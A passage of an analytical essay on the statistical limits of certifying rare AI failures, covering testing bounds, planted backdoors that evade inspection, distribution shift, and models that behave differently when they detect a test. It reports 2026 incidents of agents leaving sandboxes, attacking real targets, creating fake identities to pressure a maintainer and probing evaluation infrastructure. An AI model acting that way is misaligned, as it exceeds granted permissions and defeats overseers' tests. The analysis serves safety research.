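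Assigning a catastrophe a much larger loss doesn't help, because the margin is proportional to the width of the loss interval. A loss of a billion would make the catastrophe show up in the average, but it would also make the interval a billion wide. Dividing everything by a billion gives the original problem again.

Log loss also measures the probability a model gives to text that people wrote, whereas a harmful action occurs in text the model generates. Suppose that at every position a model shifts 1 percent of its probability to a harmful continuation that never occurs in the data. Its average loss rises by −log₂ 0.99, or 0.0145 bits, which is far less than the margin of any published bound. But when the model generates text, it chooses the harmful continuation about once every 100 tokens.

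A bound on a judge's error rate limits the probability that the judge makes a mistake, but even the best of the certified judges could approve every response in some rare catastrophic category.

### The same problem in aircraft software

Engineers who had to show that software could safely fly an aircraft faced these limits decades ago. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) discuss the requirement that a critical system in a civil aircraft have fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour. They point out that even this rate leaves a probability of about 0.1 of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years.

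They assume that failures occur at a constant but unknown rate. If a program has run for t₀ hours without failing, and the observer had no prior opinion about the rate, the probability that it runs for another t hours without failing is

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0+t}$$

So there is an even chance that it will fail within the next t₀ hours. Expecting a median of a billion hours until the first failure requires observing a billion hours, or about 114,000 years, of perfect operation.

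Prior knowledge adds two parameters, a and b, and the probability becomes

$$\left(\frac{b+t_0}{b+t_0+t}\right)^{a}$$

With a = 1, the median time to failure is b + t₀, so the observer's prior opinion counts as much as b hours of testing. Someone who tests for 1,000 hours and wants a median of a million hours needs a prior opinion equivalent to 999,000 hours of testing. Littlewood and Strigini insist that such an opinion have a scientific basis, and they doubt that experience with a development method can provide one.

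Under their formula, a 90 percent chance of no failure in N uses of a language model takes 9N failure-free trials, rather than the earlier 30N. The two figures rest on slightly different meanings of confidence. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) explains that classical confidence concerns how unlikely a failure-free record would be if the failure rate were above the limit, while Bayesian confidence is the probability that the rate is below it. The difference hardly matters to a developer, who needs more trials than uses either way.

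In the same year, Butler and Finelli of NASA reached the same conclusion by calculating how long testing would take, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. A system with a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ on a ten-hour mission has a mean time to failure of about 10¹⁰ hours. Observing one failure would take an average of 1.1 million years with one copy of the system and 114 years with 10,000 copies.

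Developers also fix the failures they find and test again, so one could try to extrapolate from the improvement. Butler and Finelli did this with data from six programs. In one, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 as testers removed the first six bugs. If that trend continued, the program would meet the aircraft standard after testers had removed 23 bugs, but finding the last of these would take 340,000 years. Across the six programs, that time ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

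Littlewood and Strigini explain that progress slows because the faults that cause frequent failures show up first, so the ones that remain are increasingly rare. They cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of execution. They also warn that a fix can introduce a new fault, and that the only way to gain confidence in a fix seems to be another long period without failures. This seems at least as relevant to language models, because retraining a model to remove one failure can change its behavior elsewhere.

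Butler and Finelli allow one exception. If a system rarely receives inputs but engineers can test each one quickly, the required testing may be feasible. At one input a month and a tenth of a second per test, their million years of testing would fall to 16 days. The exception might cover a language model that made a handful of critical decisions a year, but it would not cover a chatbot with a billion conversations a day, however many copies the developer could run at once.

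When tests reveal failures, developers also want to know whether there are other kinds they haven't seen. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) proposes to control the probability that the next output contains a failure unlike any in the record so far. It covers agents that act over many steps as well as models that give single responses. Separating new failures from known ones is useful because developers can work on the known ones, but it doesn't make clean trials more informative. If n fresh trials show no new kind of failure, the limit on the probability of a new kind is again 3/n.

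### Assumptions that reduce the testing

Researchers who assess autonomous vehicles have tried to use prior evidence without specifying a complete prior distribution. An engineer might state only 90 percent confidence that the failure rate is below 10⁻¹⁰. Many priors fit that statement, and *conservative Bayesian inference* uses the one that gives the least confidence in the final claim. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) concludes that fairly high prior confidence could reduce the necessary testing to a feasible amount.

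In this example, the worst prior puts 90 percent of its weight on a failure rate of 10⁻¹⁰ and the rest just above the target of 10⁻⁹. Reaching 95 percent confidence then takes about 830 million failure-free uses instead of 3 billion, but most of that confidence was there before testing began.

Evidence can also accumulate during use. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a method that ties staged deployment to conservative predictions for a limited period ahead, so that exposure starts small and grows with the record of safe operation. This is sensible for car accidents but less helpful if a single failure would be intolerable, because each use in the early stages is as dangerous as each use in the later ones.

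Knowing how a failure comes about can reduce the number of trials needed far more. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) consider a dangerous task that requires an AI agent to pass several milestones in order. Evaluators start the agent at each milestone and record whether it gets past. Suppose there are four milestones and the agent fails all of its 133 trials at each. By their theorem, the probability that it completes the task in one uninterrupted run is then at most one in a billion, with 95 percent confidence. This takes 532 trials, whereas testing only uninterrupted runs would take 3 billion, because the theorem multiplies four limits that are each well under 1 percent.

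The probability of completion rises with the number of attempts and depends on how much progress the agent keeps after a failure. In the paper's example, the agent has failed ten trials at each of four milestones, and the goal is to show with 97.5 percent confidence that the completion probability is at most 1 percent. If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, the trials are enough to show this for at least 169 attempts, counting each try at a milestone as one attempt. If the agent keeps its progress, they are enough for only 10.

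The multiplication relies on the assumption that, after any history, the agent's chance of passing a milestone is no higher than its chance in the trials. The trials don't test this assumption. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues give a counterexample in which a hidden variable is on with probability r for a whole series of attempts, and every attempt succeeds if it is on and fails if it is off. The agent then completes a two-milestone task with probability r, whereas multiplying gives r². For an AI agent, the hidden variable could be any circumstance in which it uses abilities that it didn't show in the trials.

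Adding a monitor relies on a similar assumption. If a model fails once in 100,000 uses and a monitor misses one failure in 10,000, together they let through one failure in a billion uses only if the monitor does as well on the model's actual failures as on the examples in its own test. Software engineers once hoped to multiply small failure probabilities in the same way, by having separate teams write versions of the same program. Littlewood and Strigini report that the gain in experiments was much smaller than independent failures would imply, partly because an input that is hard for one version tends to be hard for the others. Butler and Finelli add that no feasible experiment could confirm independence at the level aircraft require.

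### A short description can contain an exception

Let h be a model that behaves well. Let h′ be the same model with one added rule, "behave normally unless X", where X is a rare condition under which h′ does something catastrophic. Suppose the rule takes 1,000 bits to describe, or 125 bytes, which is about the length of a sentence.

For a 7-billion-parameter model and 1.2 trillion tokens, the rule adds 1,000 × 0.693/(1.2×10¹²), or about 6×10⁻¹⁰ nats, to the complexity per token, and the margin of 1.2 bits grows by about 4×10⁻⁸ bits. If X doesn't occur in the sample, the two models have the same empirical risk. If X occurs in one conversation in a billion, a sample of 300,567 conversations has only a 0.03 percent chance of containing it.

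In practice the rule may add nothing to the file's length, because at a fixed 2 bits per weight, storing an exception in the existing weights does not lengthen the file. The short adaptations of safety classifiers leave less room for a new exception. However, the decoder contains the whole pretrained model, so any exception already in that model adds no length either. The tightest bounds therefore count the smallest part of the model's behavior toward the file's length.

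The theorem holds for both models. Their error rates differ by at most the probability of X, so both have a low average error. Like h, h′ has a short description and a low loss on the sample, but it is unsafe, so those two properties are not enough to show that a model is safe.

The prior only divides up δ among models and doesn't describe how often training produces each one. So although h′ has only 2^(−1,000) times the prior weight of h, that doesn't show that training is unlikely to produce h′. There are also up to 2^1,000 different 1,000-bit rules, and the models that use them can together have about as much prior weight as h. To show that simplicity counts against exceptions, we would need a separate argument about which solutions training selects.

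### Backdoors that efficient tests cannot find

Someone who trains a model could add such an exception deliberately. A *backdoor* is a hidden mechanism that changes a model's output when the input has a secret feature. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that a malicious trainer can hide one from any efficient test. In the paper's example, a bank pays another company to train a classifier for loan applications. The bank can check the classifier's accuracy on held-out applications, but the company could still get any application approved by changing a few insignificant details.

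Their first theorem covers an inspector who can run the classifier but not look inside it. If secure digital signatures exist, a trainer can turn any classifier into a backdoored one that gives different outputs only on certain inputs, and no efficient algorithm can find even one of those inputs without the secret key. The backdoored classifier therefore does about as well on new data as the original. Seeing some of the altered inputs doesn't help an outsider construct more.

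The second theorem covers an inspector who has the complete classifier and its training data. It applies to two relatively simple learning methods, random Fourier features and a type of network with a single hidden layer. The malicious trainer runs the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data and tampers only with its random numbers. If certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers and statisticians believe, no efficient algorithm can tell the resulting classifier from an honestly trained one.

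A compression bound is calculated from the model and the data. If an efficient compressor produced noticeably longer descriptions for backdoored classifiers, description length would be a test for backdoors, which the second theorem rules out. So for these learning methods, honest and backdoored classifiers must get practically the same bounds. Goldwasser and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about robustness, that an inspector could be unable to distinguish a classifier that small changes to the input never fool from one that a small change to any input can fool.

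Further training does not reliably remove a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues show that backdoors based on signatures can survive additional steps of gradient descent, but leave open whether the backdoors of the second theorem can. Adding random noise to the inputs can neutralize a backdoor, but only if the defender knows roughly how large the attacker's changes are. The bank could also supply the random numbers and demand a proof that the company ran the training correctly. This would work if the bank needs the company only for computing power, but it is much harder if the bank also relies on the company to decide how to train the classifier.

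The theorems are about classifiers, and the second doesn't cover deep networks such as language models. But they show that, for some models, even a thorough inspection of the finished model, including its average performance, can miss a dangerous exception.

### Does ordinary training produce such exceptions?

If someone cites the theorems as a reason to expect catastrophe, a developer can fairly object that all these exceptions are hypothetical or deliberate. Goldwasser and colleagues assume a malicious trainer who has a secret key or carefully chooses the random numbers, and honest training involves neither. The fact that backdoors can exist isn't evidence that they arise by themselves. If X never occurs in the training data, training doesn't reward a special rule for X.

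But training doesn't penalize bad behavior under X either. The model has to do something when X occurs, and no example in the data determines what it does. Nobody planted the faults that surfaced once in 5,000 years of execution. But people wrote that software line by line, and trained networks may fail differently. Jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training, are closer evidence. Wu and Hilton cite them as a case in which inputs that were very rare in training become much more likely because someone chooses them. So ordinary training does leave some exceptions. It remains unknown whether they include catastrophic ones, and how often the conditions for those would arise in use.

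An experiment could narrow down how often ordinary training produces dangerous conditional behavior. Researchers would search many ordinarily trained models for such behavior, and plant it in other models to measure how often the search succeeds. If the search found every planted behavior and nothing in 20 ordinary models, the 95 percent upper limit on the share of ordinary training runs that produce detectable behavior of this kind would be about 14 percent. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, a method that has succeeded n times out of n has a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) of succeeding again, so after 20 successes the chance of failure on the next run is still 4.5 percent. They warn that such calculations require the new product to be similar to the old ones, and a developer's newest model usually differs from its predecessors in size and training. Planted behavior may also be easier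 to find than behavior that arises by accident.

One confirmed catastrophic exception that nobody planted would show that ordinary training can produce such exceptions. A sample isn't enough to show that a particular model has none. That would take either a theorem about which models the training procedure can produce or a proof about the finished model that covers every input on which X could hold. For the learning methods in Goldwasser and colleagues' second theorem, no efficient inspection of the finished model could supply such a proof, so the proof would also have to use evidence about the training, such as where the random numbers came from.

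## When deployment differs from the sampled distribution

The limits on certifying that failures are rare apply even when deployment inputs come from the same distribution as the sample. For a language model that acts on someone's behalf, they rarely come from the same distribution, so a failure that is rare in the sample can be common in deployment.

### From web text to an acting model

Suppose a coding agent reads a bug report, edits files and runs programs until the bug is gone. The agent is a language model, and its base model has a non-vacuous bound on its loss on web text.

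The token-level bound of Lotfi and colleagues doesn't cover the bug report, because the report is a new context and the bound averages only over contexts in its sample. A document-level bound covers new documents, but only those from the same source of web pages, which doesn't include a company's private code.

Once the agent writes something, its context includes its own output, whereas people wrote every context in the sampled text. If the agent gets a file name wrong in its third step, it has to continue from text that contains the mistake, and the bound doesn't cover its predictions there.

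Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning change the model itself. Anyone with the new weights can recompute the bound, but it still applies only to the model's loss on web text. Reinforcement learning rewards the agent for fixing bugs rather than for predicting what a person would have written, so a low loss on web text is even less informative about the agent's actions.

Tools add error messages, search results and file contents to the context, and the agent's actions affect which of these come next. A long task may involve thousands of such steps. The distribution of inputs therefore can no longer be described without knowing how the model behaves.

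Some users also search for failures, trying prompts until one works, then reusing and sharing it. Lamb and colleagues state that a judge's certificate assumes a fixed generator and a fixed distribution of prompts. The certificate therefore covers attacks only at the rates at which they occur in the sample.

Finally, a model may behave differently when its context indicates that it is in a test.

### How much a shift can multiply a failure probability

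Let P be the distribution of inputs that someone sampled and Q the distribution in deployment. (In the PAC-Bayes bounds, these letters stood for distributions over models.) The model stays the same, and E is the set of inputs on which it fails. The *density ratio* r(x) = dQ/dP(x) is how many times likelier an input x is in deployment than in the sampled distribution. Then

$$Q(E)=\int_E r\,dP\;\le\;\Big(\sup_x r(x)\Big)\,P(E)$$

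If tests bound the failure probability at one in a million, and no input is more than 100 times as likely in deployment as in testing, the failure probability in deployment is at most one in 10,000. Lowering that bound to one in a million takes 100 times as many trials without a failure.

The same inequality holds for average losses that are never negative. Even a small ratio can make the published bounds vacuous. A ratio of 3 raises the lowest certified error rate for a safety judge from 16.9 percent to 50.7 percent, which is worse than guessing. A ratio of 3.5 raises LLaMA2-7B's bound from 4.28 bits to just above the 14.97 bits of uniform guessing, even on the generous assumption that the bound applies to new contexts.

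The two sides of the inequality are equal when every input in E has the maximum ratio. An attacker can bring this about. If one jailbreak works every time and the attacker uses nothing else, then Q(E) = 1 for that attacker's conversations, however small P(E) was. If an input can occur in deployment but has probability zero under P, the supremum is infinite and the inequality puts no limit on Q(E). Any prompt about an event after the sample was complete is such an input.

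For long texts, the ratio can be enormous even if the probability of each token barely changes. Suppose that at every position some tokens are 1.1 times as likely in deployment as in the sample, and none exceeds that ratio. A text of 1,000 such tokens has a ratio of 1.1^1,000, or about 2.5×10⁴¹. Multiplying any measurable failure probability by this number gives a bound far above 1, which is uninformative.

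The supremum depends on the most extreme text, which may almost never occur. The *Rényi divergence* uses an average of the ratio instead. For any α > 1,

$$D_\alpha(Q\,\|\,P)=\frac{1}{\alpha-1}\ln\mathbb{E}_{P}\big[r^\alpha\big]$$

and Hölder's inequality gives

$$Q(E)\;\le\;\Big(P(E)\,e^{D_\alpha(Q\|P)}\Big)^{\frac{\alpha-1}{\alpha}}$$

As α grows, this approaches the first inequality. A smaller α gives less weight to extreme ratios but raises P(E) to a lower power. With α = 2 the power is 1/2, so a failure probability of one in a billion gives a bound of about one in 32,000 before accounting for the divergence.

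Suppose that at each position, tokens with half of the probability become 1.1 times as likely and the rest become 0.9 times as likely. The average of r² is then 1.01 for one token and 1.01^1,000, or about 21,000, for the whole text. If P(E) is one in a billion, the inequality with α = 2 limits Q(E) to 0.46 percent. The supremum gave no limit at all, but this one is still 4.6 million times P(E). An increase of roughly this size can actually occur. If the failures are the texts with the most tokens of the likelier kind, Q(E) is about 0.2 percent.

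A shift might also leave the failure probability unchanged or reduce it, if failures are unrelated to the inputs that became more likely. The developer would have to know something about the failures to tell whether the shift had this effect. Deployment logs don't easily answer this question, since they can also miss a rare type of input.

### What domain adaptation needs to know

Domain adaptation is the study of classifiers trained on data from one source and used on data from another. Its best-known bound measures a shift only to the extent that it affects the classifiers under consideration. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, give the example of a spam filter that learns from the email of many current users and must then work for a new one. The current users' email is the source domain S, and the new user's email is the target domain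 T. Each domain has its own input distribution and its own rule for correct labels. A filter h has error rate ε_S(h) on the source and ε_T(h) on the target.

Their simplest bound adds the source error, the L1 or variation divergence between the two input distributions, and the difference between the labeling rules. The divergence is twice the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event. Ben-David and colleagues object to it because nobody can estimate it accurately from finite samples of arbitrary distributions, and because it includes differences that don't affect the classifier. For example, if the new user's messages all carried an extra header that the filter ignores, the divergence could be at its maximum of 2.

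Their main bound avoids both problems:

$$\varepsilon_T(h)\;\le\;\varepsilon_S(h)+\tfrac12\,d_{\mathcal H\Delta\mathcal H}(S,T)+\lambda,\qquad \lambda=\min_{h'\in\mathcal H}\big[\varepsilon_S(h')+\varepsilon_T(h')\big]$$

Here $\mathcal H$ is the class of possible classifiers. Two classifiers in $\mathcal H$ may disagree at different rates on source and target inputs. The middle term, half the divergence, is the largest difference between these two rates over all such pairs. The divergence can be estimated without labels by training another classifier to distinguish source inputs from target inputs. The less accurate the best such classifier is, the smaller the divergence.

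The last term, λ, is the *joint error*, the lowest sum of source and target errors that any one classifier in the class can have. If h* is the classifier that achieves it, h can be wrong on the target only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree. Their disagreement on the target is at most their disagreement on the source plus half the divergence. Their disagreement on the source is at most the sum of their source errors. Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

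Computing λ requires the target error of h*, and therefore labels from deployment. Suppose the new user gets the same kinds of email as everyone else but wants exactly the messages that the others call spam. The divergence is zero, but a filter is right about a message for the new user exactly when it is wrong for the others. Every filter's two error rates therefore add up to 1, so λ = 1. If the new user agreed with everyone else, λ would be 0 for a class that contains a perfect filter, but the unlabeled email would look the same, so no amount of it can distinguish the two situations.

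Ben-David and colleagues expect the labeling rules to differ little in practice. This assumption is reasonable for spam but less safe for an agent's actions. Deleting a database is harmless if it is a test copy and disastrous if it is the only copy, even if the agent's context is identical in both cases.

For rare failures, the bound would be of little use even with λ = 0, because it adds the effect of the shift to the error rate instead of multiplying. A shift that changes some rate of disagreement by one percentage point adds a full point to the bound, however small the source error was. Estimating the divergence from m′ unlabeled inputs per domain adds a further term:

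$$4\sqrt{\frac{2d\ln(2m')+\ln\frac{2}{\delta}}{m'}}$$

where d is the VC dimension of the class. Even with d = 1 and δ = 0.05, reducing this term to one in a billion takes more than 10²¹ inputs from each domain.

Some labels from deployment do help. Ben-David and colleagues also analyze training that gives weight w to target errors and 1 − w to source errors. The weighted error differs from the true target error by at most

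$$(1-w)\left(\tfrac12\,d_{\mathcal H\Delta\mathcal H}(S,T)+\lambda\right)$$

Increasing the weight w on target data reduces the effect of the unknown λ, but λ disappears from the bound only at w = 1, where the source data are ignored. The developer could then test the finished model on the labeled examples from deployment, without any theory of distribution shift.

### Errors that build up over a task

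An agent can cause a distribution shift without any change in its users or tasks, because its own mistakes affect what it encounters next. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) analyzes this for imitation learning, which trains a model to copy an expert's actions from recorded demonstrations. Pretraining is a form of imitation learning, with human writers as the experts.

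Suppose a task has T steps, and the model makes a mistake with average probability ε in the situations the expert encounters. The model stays in such situations until its first mistake. After that, it may reach situations that no demonstration covers, and it could make a mistake at every remaining step. The probability of at least one mistake is at most Tε, and a first mistake leads to at most T mistakes in total, so the expected number of mistakes is at most T²ε. For a task of 100 steps and an error probability of one in 1,000, this bound is 10 mistakes per task. If mistakes had no effect on later steps, the expected number would be 0.1.

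Ross and Bagnell proposed moving control gradually from the expert to the model during training, and tested this on a racing game and Mario Bros. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010) shows that letting the expert correct the model in situations the model itself gets into can make the number of mistakes grow linearly in T, the number of steps.

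A catastrophe that can happen only once doesn't require the quadratic bound. If the expert never causes it, and the model can only cause it after a mistake, its probability over T steps is at most Tε, where ε is the error probability per step. But keeping this bound below one in a billion over 1,000 steps requires ε to be below 10⁻¹².

That requirement is so strict because it assumes any mistake could be fatal. Most mistakes are harmless, but an error rate doesn't distinguish them from the rest. *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2014) gives the example of driving near the edge of a cliff. A method that counts all disagreements with the expert equally may learn to drive off the cliff, because once the car is over the edge, the expert would just go straight, which is easy to imitate. Even a crude estimate of each action's long-term consequences can prevent this, but whoever makes the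 estimate has to know about the cliff.

#### Can log loss avoid the quadratic growth?

In 2024, Foster, Block and Misra replied that imitation from recorded demonstrations can avoid quadratic growth if training uses the log loss, as pretraining does. Summed over the steps of a demonstration, the log loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the expert's whole sequence of actions. Minimizing it therefore favors models that reproduce complete demonstrations.

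Suppose a class of N models includes one that acts exactly like the expert, and training picks the model with the lowest log loss on n independent demonstrations. Let E be any event that never happens when the expert does the task. By a standard argument about log loss, with probability at least 1 − δ,

$$\Pr\nolimits_{\text{model}}(E)\;\le\;\frac{2\ln\frac{N}{\delta}}{n}$$

The number of steps doesn't appear in the formula. A deterministic expert never departs from its own behavior, so E can be the event that the model departs from the expert anywhere in the task. The formula then limits the total damage too.

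The result requires that the class contain the expert's behavior, that the total payoff of a task lie within a limited range, and that the complexity of the class be small relative to the number of demonstrations. These conditions are reasonable for a guarantee about average performance, but all three cause problems when the failure is rare and catastrophic.

With 2^80 candidates, as for the 80-bit safety classifiers, and δ = 0.05, lowering the limit to one in a billion takes about 117 billion complete demonstrations. A general-purpose model belongs to a far larger class. It is also implausible that any model in the class matches the expert exactly at this scale. If even the best one does something the expert never would on one task in a million, more demonstrations can't bring the probability below that. The guarantee on average performance weakens in proportion to the range of payoffs,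 so counting a catastrophe as a very large loss helps no more than it did with the earlier bounds.

The theorem also assumes that the model will face the same kinds of tasks in deployment as in the demonstrations. It doesn't cover reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from rewards instead of an expert's actions.

### Agents that left their task in 2026

Results from 2026 show how much a failure rate can depend on the test. In July, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, found that some of its test agents had targeted real people and organizations while trying to solve a cybersecurity challenge in a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs with seven models and counts 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, in 10 of the runs. All 19 came from two models, Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI's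 totals imply that Mythos 5 accounted for nine of those 10 runs.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 122 | 10 | 19 |

In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project and created fake identities to pressure a maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm from any of the actions.

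AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, filters that normally block dangerous behavior. In some runs, a faulty prompt implied that no solution existed within the rules, but some agents also took unsanctioned actions when their instructions were correct. AISI had not told the agents to avoid social engineering.

Ten out of 122 runs gives a 95 percent interval of roughly 4 to 15 percent if the runs are treated as independent draws from one distribution. The real uncertainty is larger because the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages for others working on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. AISI traces most of the 19 actions to a single sustained line of activity by one agent. The uncertainty would be larger still for any one model.

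A more precise figure would still describe only this mixture of models, prompts and permissions. The public versions have the classifiers switched on, and most of their users aren't asking for a cyberattack, so the rate there may be far lower. But an agent that already has a company's passwords could do damage without inventing fake identities. The transfer inequality doesn't help much, since a density ratio of about 12 is enough to raise 8 percent to 100. AISI writes that it cannot yet say how likely such behavior is in other contexts, and it reports no clear indication of similar activity outside testing.

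Rates can differ widely between tests. Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic examined 141,006 cybersecurity runs and found three incidents in which a Claude model got out of a supposedly sealed environment and gained unauthorized access to a real organization. That is about one run in 47,000. AISI's rate of one in 12 is nearly 4,000 times higher.

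The two figures are compatible because AISI gave its agents internet access, whereas Anthropic's agents got it only through a misconfiguration. Most of the 141,006 runs presumably offered no opportunity for such an incident, so a better denominator would be the number of runs in which the agent could reach the internet. OpenAI reported the same type of breakout, also due to a misconfigured test environment, in tests by Irregular, the firm that had provided Anthropic's environment. These incidents are therefore partly evidence about how one contractor set up its tests.

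The count also depends on what the monitors detect. In a separate report on cheating in its evaluations, AISI describes its measured rates as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some attempts. The report's most striking case again involved a misconfigured, unsolvable task, and the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation infrastructure.

To apply test results to deployment, one would need to know the failure rate under each combination of conditions c, such as internet access, active classifiers and a solvable task, and how often each combination occurs in use:

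$$Q(E)=\sum_c Q(c)\,P(E\mid c)$$

This calculation assumes that, under the same conditions, the model behaves the same in use as it did in the test.

### When a model can tell a test from real use

That assumption fails if the model's context reveals whether it is in a test and its behavior depends on this. Suppose the model again follows the rule "behave normally unless X", where X is some sign of real use, such as a customer's genuine account history. X appears in a fraction p of tests and a fraction q of deployments. If the model fails with probability f when X is present and never otherwise, its failure probability is pf in tests and qf in deployment. If X appears in one test in 10,000 and in 99 percent of deployments, failures are 9,900 times as common in deployment. If X appears in no tests, more tests of the same kind will never reveal the failure.

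Anthropic's three incidents offer some evidence that models differ in how they respond to such signs. Help Net Security reports that the prompts described the environment as having no internet access. Opus 4.7, the oldest of the three models, recognized that it had reached real production systems but continued its attack. Mythos 5 noted that it was on the live internet and that its actions would be a real attack, but then decided it was in a simulation. An internal research model concluded that the target was real and stopped, although Anthropic thought even this model had gone too far.

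The research model behaved more safely when it saw evidence that its target was real, so a test that looks artificial can overstate the danger as well as understate it. Mythos 5's mistake is a different problem, because a model that behaves worse in apparent simulations may do real damage when it mistakes the real world for a simulation. Three incidents aren't enough to estimate how often either happens, and AISI is also unsure when its agents understood that their actions were real.

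Testers can reduce the difference between p and q by making tests more realistic. AISI allowed internet access partly for this reason, and that access let the agents contact real people. AISI is now building finer controls for its simulated networks to keep the tests realistic while restricting what the agents can reach.

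## Estimating the probability of rare outputs directly

To predict how often a model will fail in deployment, a developer needs its failure probability under each combination of conditions. Counting failures in tests can't establish this probability when failures are rare, because n tests without a failure are compatible with any probability up to about 3/n. Some researchers therefore estimate the probability of one precisely defined event, giving up the guarantee that a proven limit on an average would provide.

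A direct estimate of a rare output's probability can go far below 3/n because it uses more information than a count of failures. Some methods search for inputs that cause the failure, and others use the numbers a model computes while producing its output. Others assume that very rare events continue a pattern found among more common ones. The accuracy of the estimate is limited by the quality of the search or the assumption behind it.

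### A test problem with known answers

Wu and Hilton set up a version of the problem in which they could check the answers. Inputs come from an exactly specified distribution D, and the model M always outputs the token with the highest score, or logit. For a target token t, the task is to estimate

$$p=\Pr_{x\sim D}[M(x)=t]$$

with far fewer than 1/p runs of the model. Nobody has to judge whether an output is harmful, because the target token stands in for the failure.

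The researchers tested small transformers (the type of network behind current language models) with one, two and four layers. They used eight distributions over inputs of 21 to 34 tokens, such as random hexadecimal strings or English words, and drew each token independently. For each model and distribution, they ran 2³² inputs, about 4.3 billion, and chose 256 target tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Each method then had only 65,536 runs, too few for direct sampling to find most of these tokens even once.

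*Importance sampling* draws inputs from a different distribution D′, called the proposal, under which the target is more common. It then corrects for the change:

$$p=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D'}\left[\frac{D(x)}{D'(x)}\,\mathbf 1[M(x)=t]\right]$$

Suppose the target has probability 10⁻⁷ under D, but one input in ten from the proposal produces it. A thousand inputs then contain about 100 hits, each with a weight of about 10⁻⁶, and the average over all thousand is 10⁻⁷.

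Wu and Hilton use gradients to find a good proposal. These estimate how the target's score would change if an input token were different. Their simpler method makes tokens that raise the score more likely at each position separately. Their other method replaces one token at a time, favoring inputs that give the target a high score. It can find tokens that raise the score only in combination, and it did better on the larger models.

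*Activation extrapolation* uses activations, the numbers inside the network, from ordinary inputs, so it doesn't require an input that produces the target. Wu and Hilton's main version takes the activations just before the model scores the possible tokens and splits them into a part along a direction that favors the target and a remainder. It combines the first part from each input with the remainder from every input, then counts the combinations that would give the target the highest score. With 65,536 inputs, there are 4.3 billion combinations. The method assumes that the two parts are independent, but the construction only makes them uncorrelated.

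Importance sampling gave the best estimates, followed by this activation method. A simpler method, which fits a normal distribution to the gap between the target's score and the highest score, barely improved on a constant guess.

Wu and Hilton remain interested in the runner-up, which is based on activations, because finding an input that produces the rare output can be infeasible. Their example is a model that computes SHA-256, a cryptographic function whose output looks random. Nobody could find an input that leads to a particular output, so importance sampling would estimate its probability as zero. Yet the probability is easy to estimate by treating the output as random. No efficient search can find inputs that trigger the cryptographic backdoors described by Goldwasser and colleagues either, though it is unclear whether a method based on activations would do better against them.

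Researchers also hope to use the estimates in training. Training a model to lower an importance-sampling estimate amounts to adversarial training, the standard practice of finding failures and training on them. Lowering an estimate based on activations might also reduce failures that no search has found.

Another possible use is to detect models that behave well only in tests. A tester would choose a distribution broad enough to give some probability to every input that could occur in deployment, then estimate the probability of catastrophe under it. In the talk *Low probability estimation*, Hilton (2025) gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. If texts that imply this date make up 10⁻²⁰ of the broad distribution, the estimate would have to be accurate down to that level, far below the 10⁻⁹ of these experiments. The definition of catastrophe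 would also have to be strict enough that a harmless model could never meet it by accident.

The experiments test much simpler behavior than the failures that worry people, which involve long outputs or a series of actions. Wu and Hilton acknowledge that independent tokens are unrealistic and that a developer could filter out a single dangerous token.

### Scoring an estimate of a tiny probability

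If the true probability is 10⁻⁹, estimates of zero and 10⁻⁷ both have a negligible squared error, although one misses the risk entirely and the other is a hundred times too high. Wu and Hilton therefore use the Itakura–Saito loss, which depends only on the ratio between the true probability p and the estimate p̂:

$$\frac{p}{\hat p}-\ln\frac{p}{\hat p}-1$$

The penalty is 6.7 for a tenfold underestimate and 1.4 for a tenfold overestimate. It is infinite for an estimate of zero, which several of the methods often return. Wu and Hilton solve this by passing each method's estimates through a formula with three adjustable constants. They fit the constants using the true probabilities of other tokens, which someone testing a real model doesn't have.

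Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, propose a loss that doesn't need this step:

$$p^{\alpha-2}\int_{p}^{\hat p}(t-p)\,(t+\varepsilon)^{-\alpha}\,dt$$

The small constant ε keeps the loss finite at zero. The factor in front ensures that an error by a given ratio produces about the same loss whether the event is rare or extremely rare. The value of α determines how much more the loss penalizes underestimates than overestimates. With α = 2 and ε = 0, this is the Itakura–Saito loss. With α = 1.5, a tenfold error in either direction gives a loss of about 3.0. For any fixed true probability, the loss is lowest when the estimate equals it.

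They also adapt *multilevel splitting*, a method for simulating rare events, which replaces one very improbable event with a series of more probable ones. Let s be the difference between the target's score and the highest score of any other token, so that the target wins when s reaches zero. For rising thresholds L₁ < L₂ < … < L_K = 0, with L₀ = −∞,

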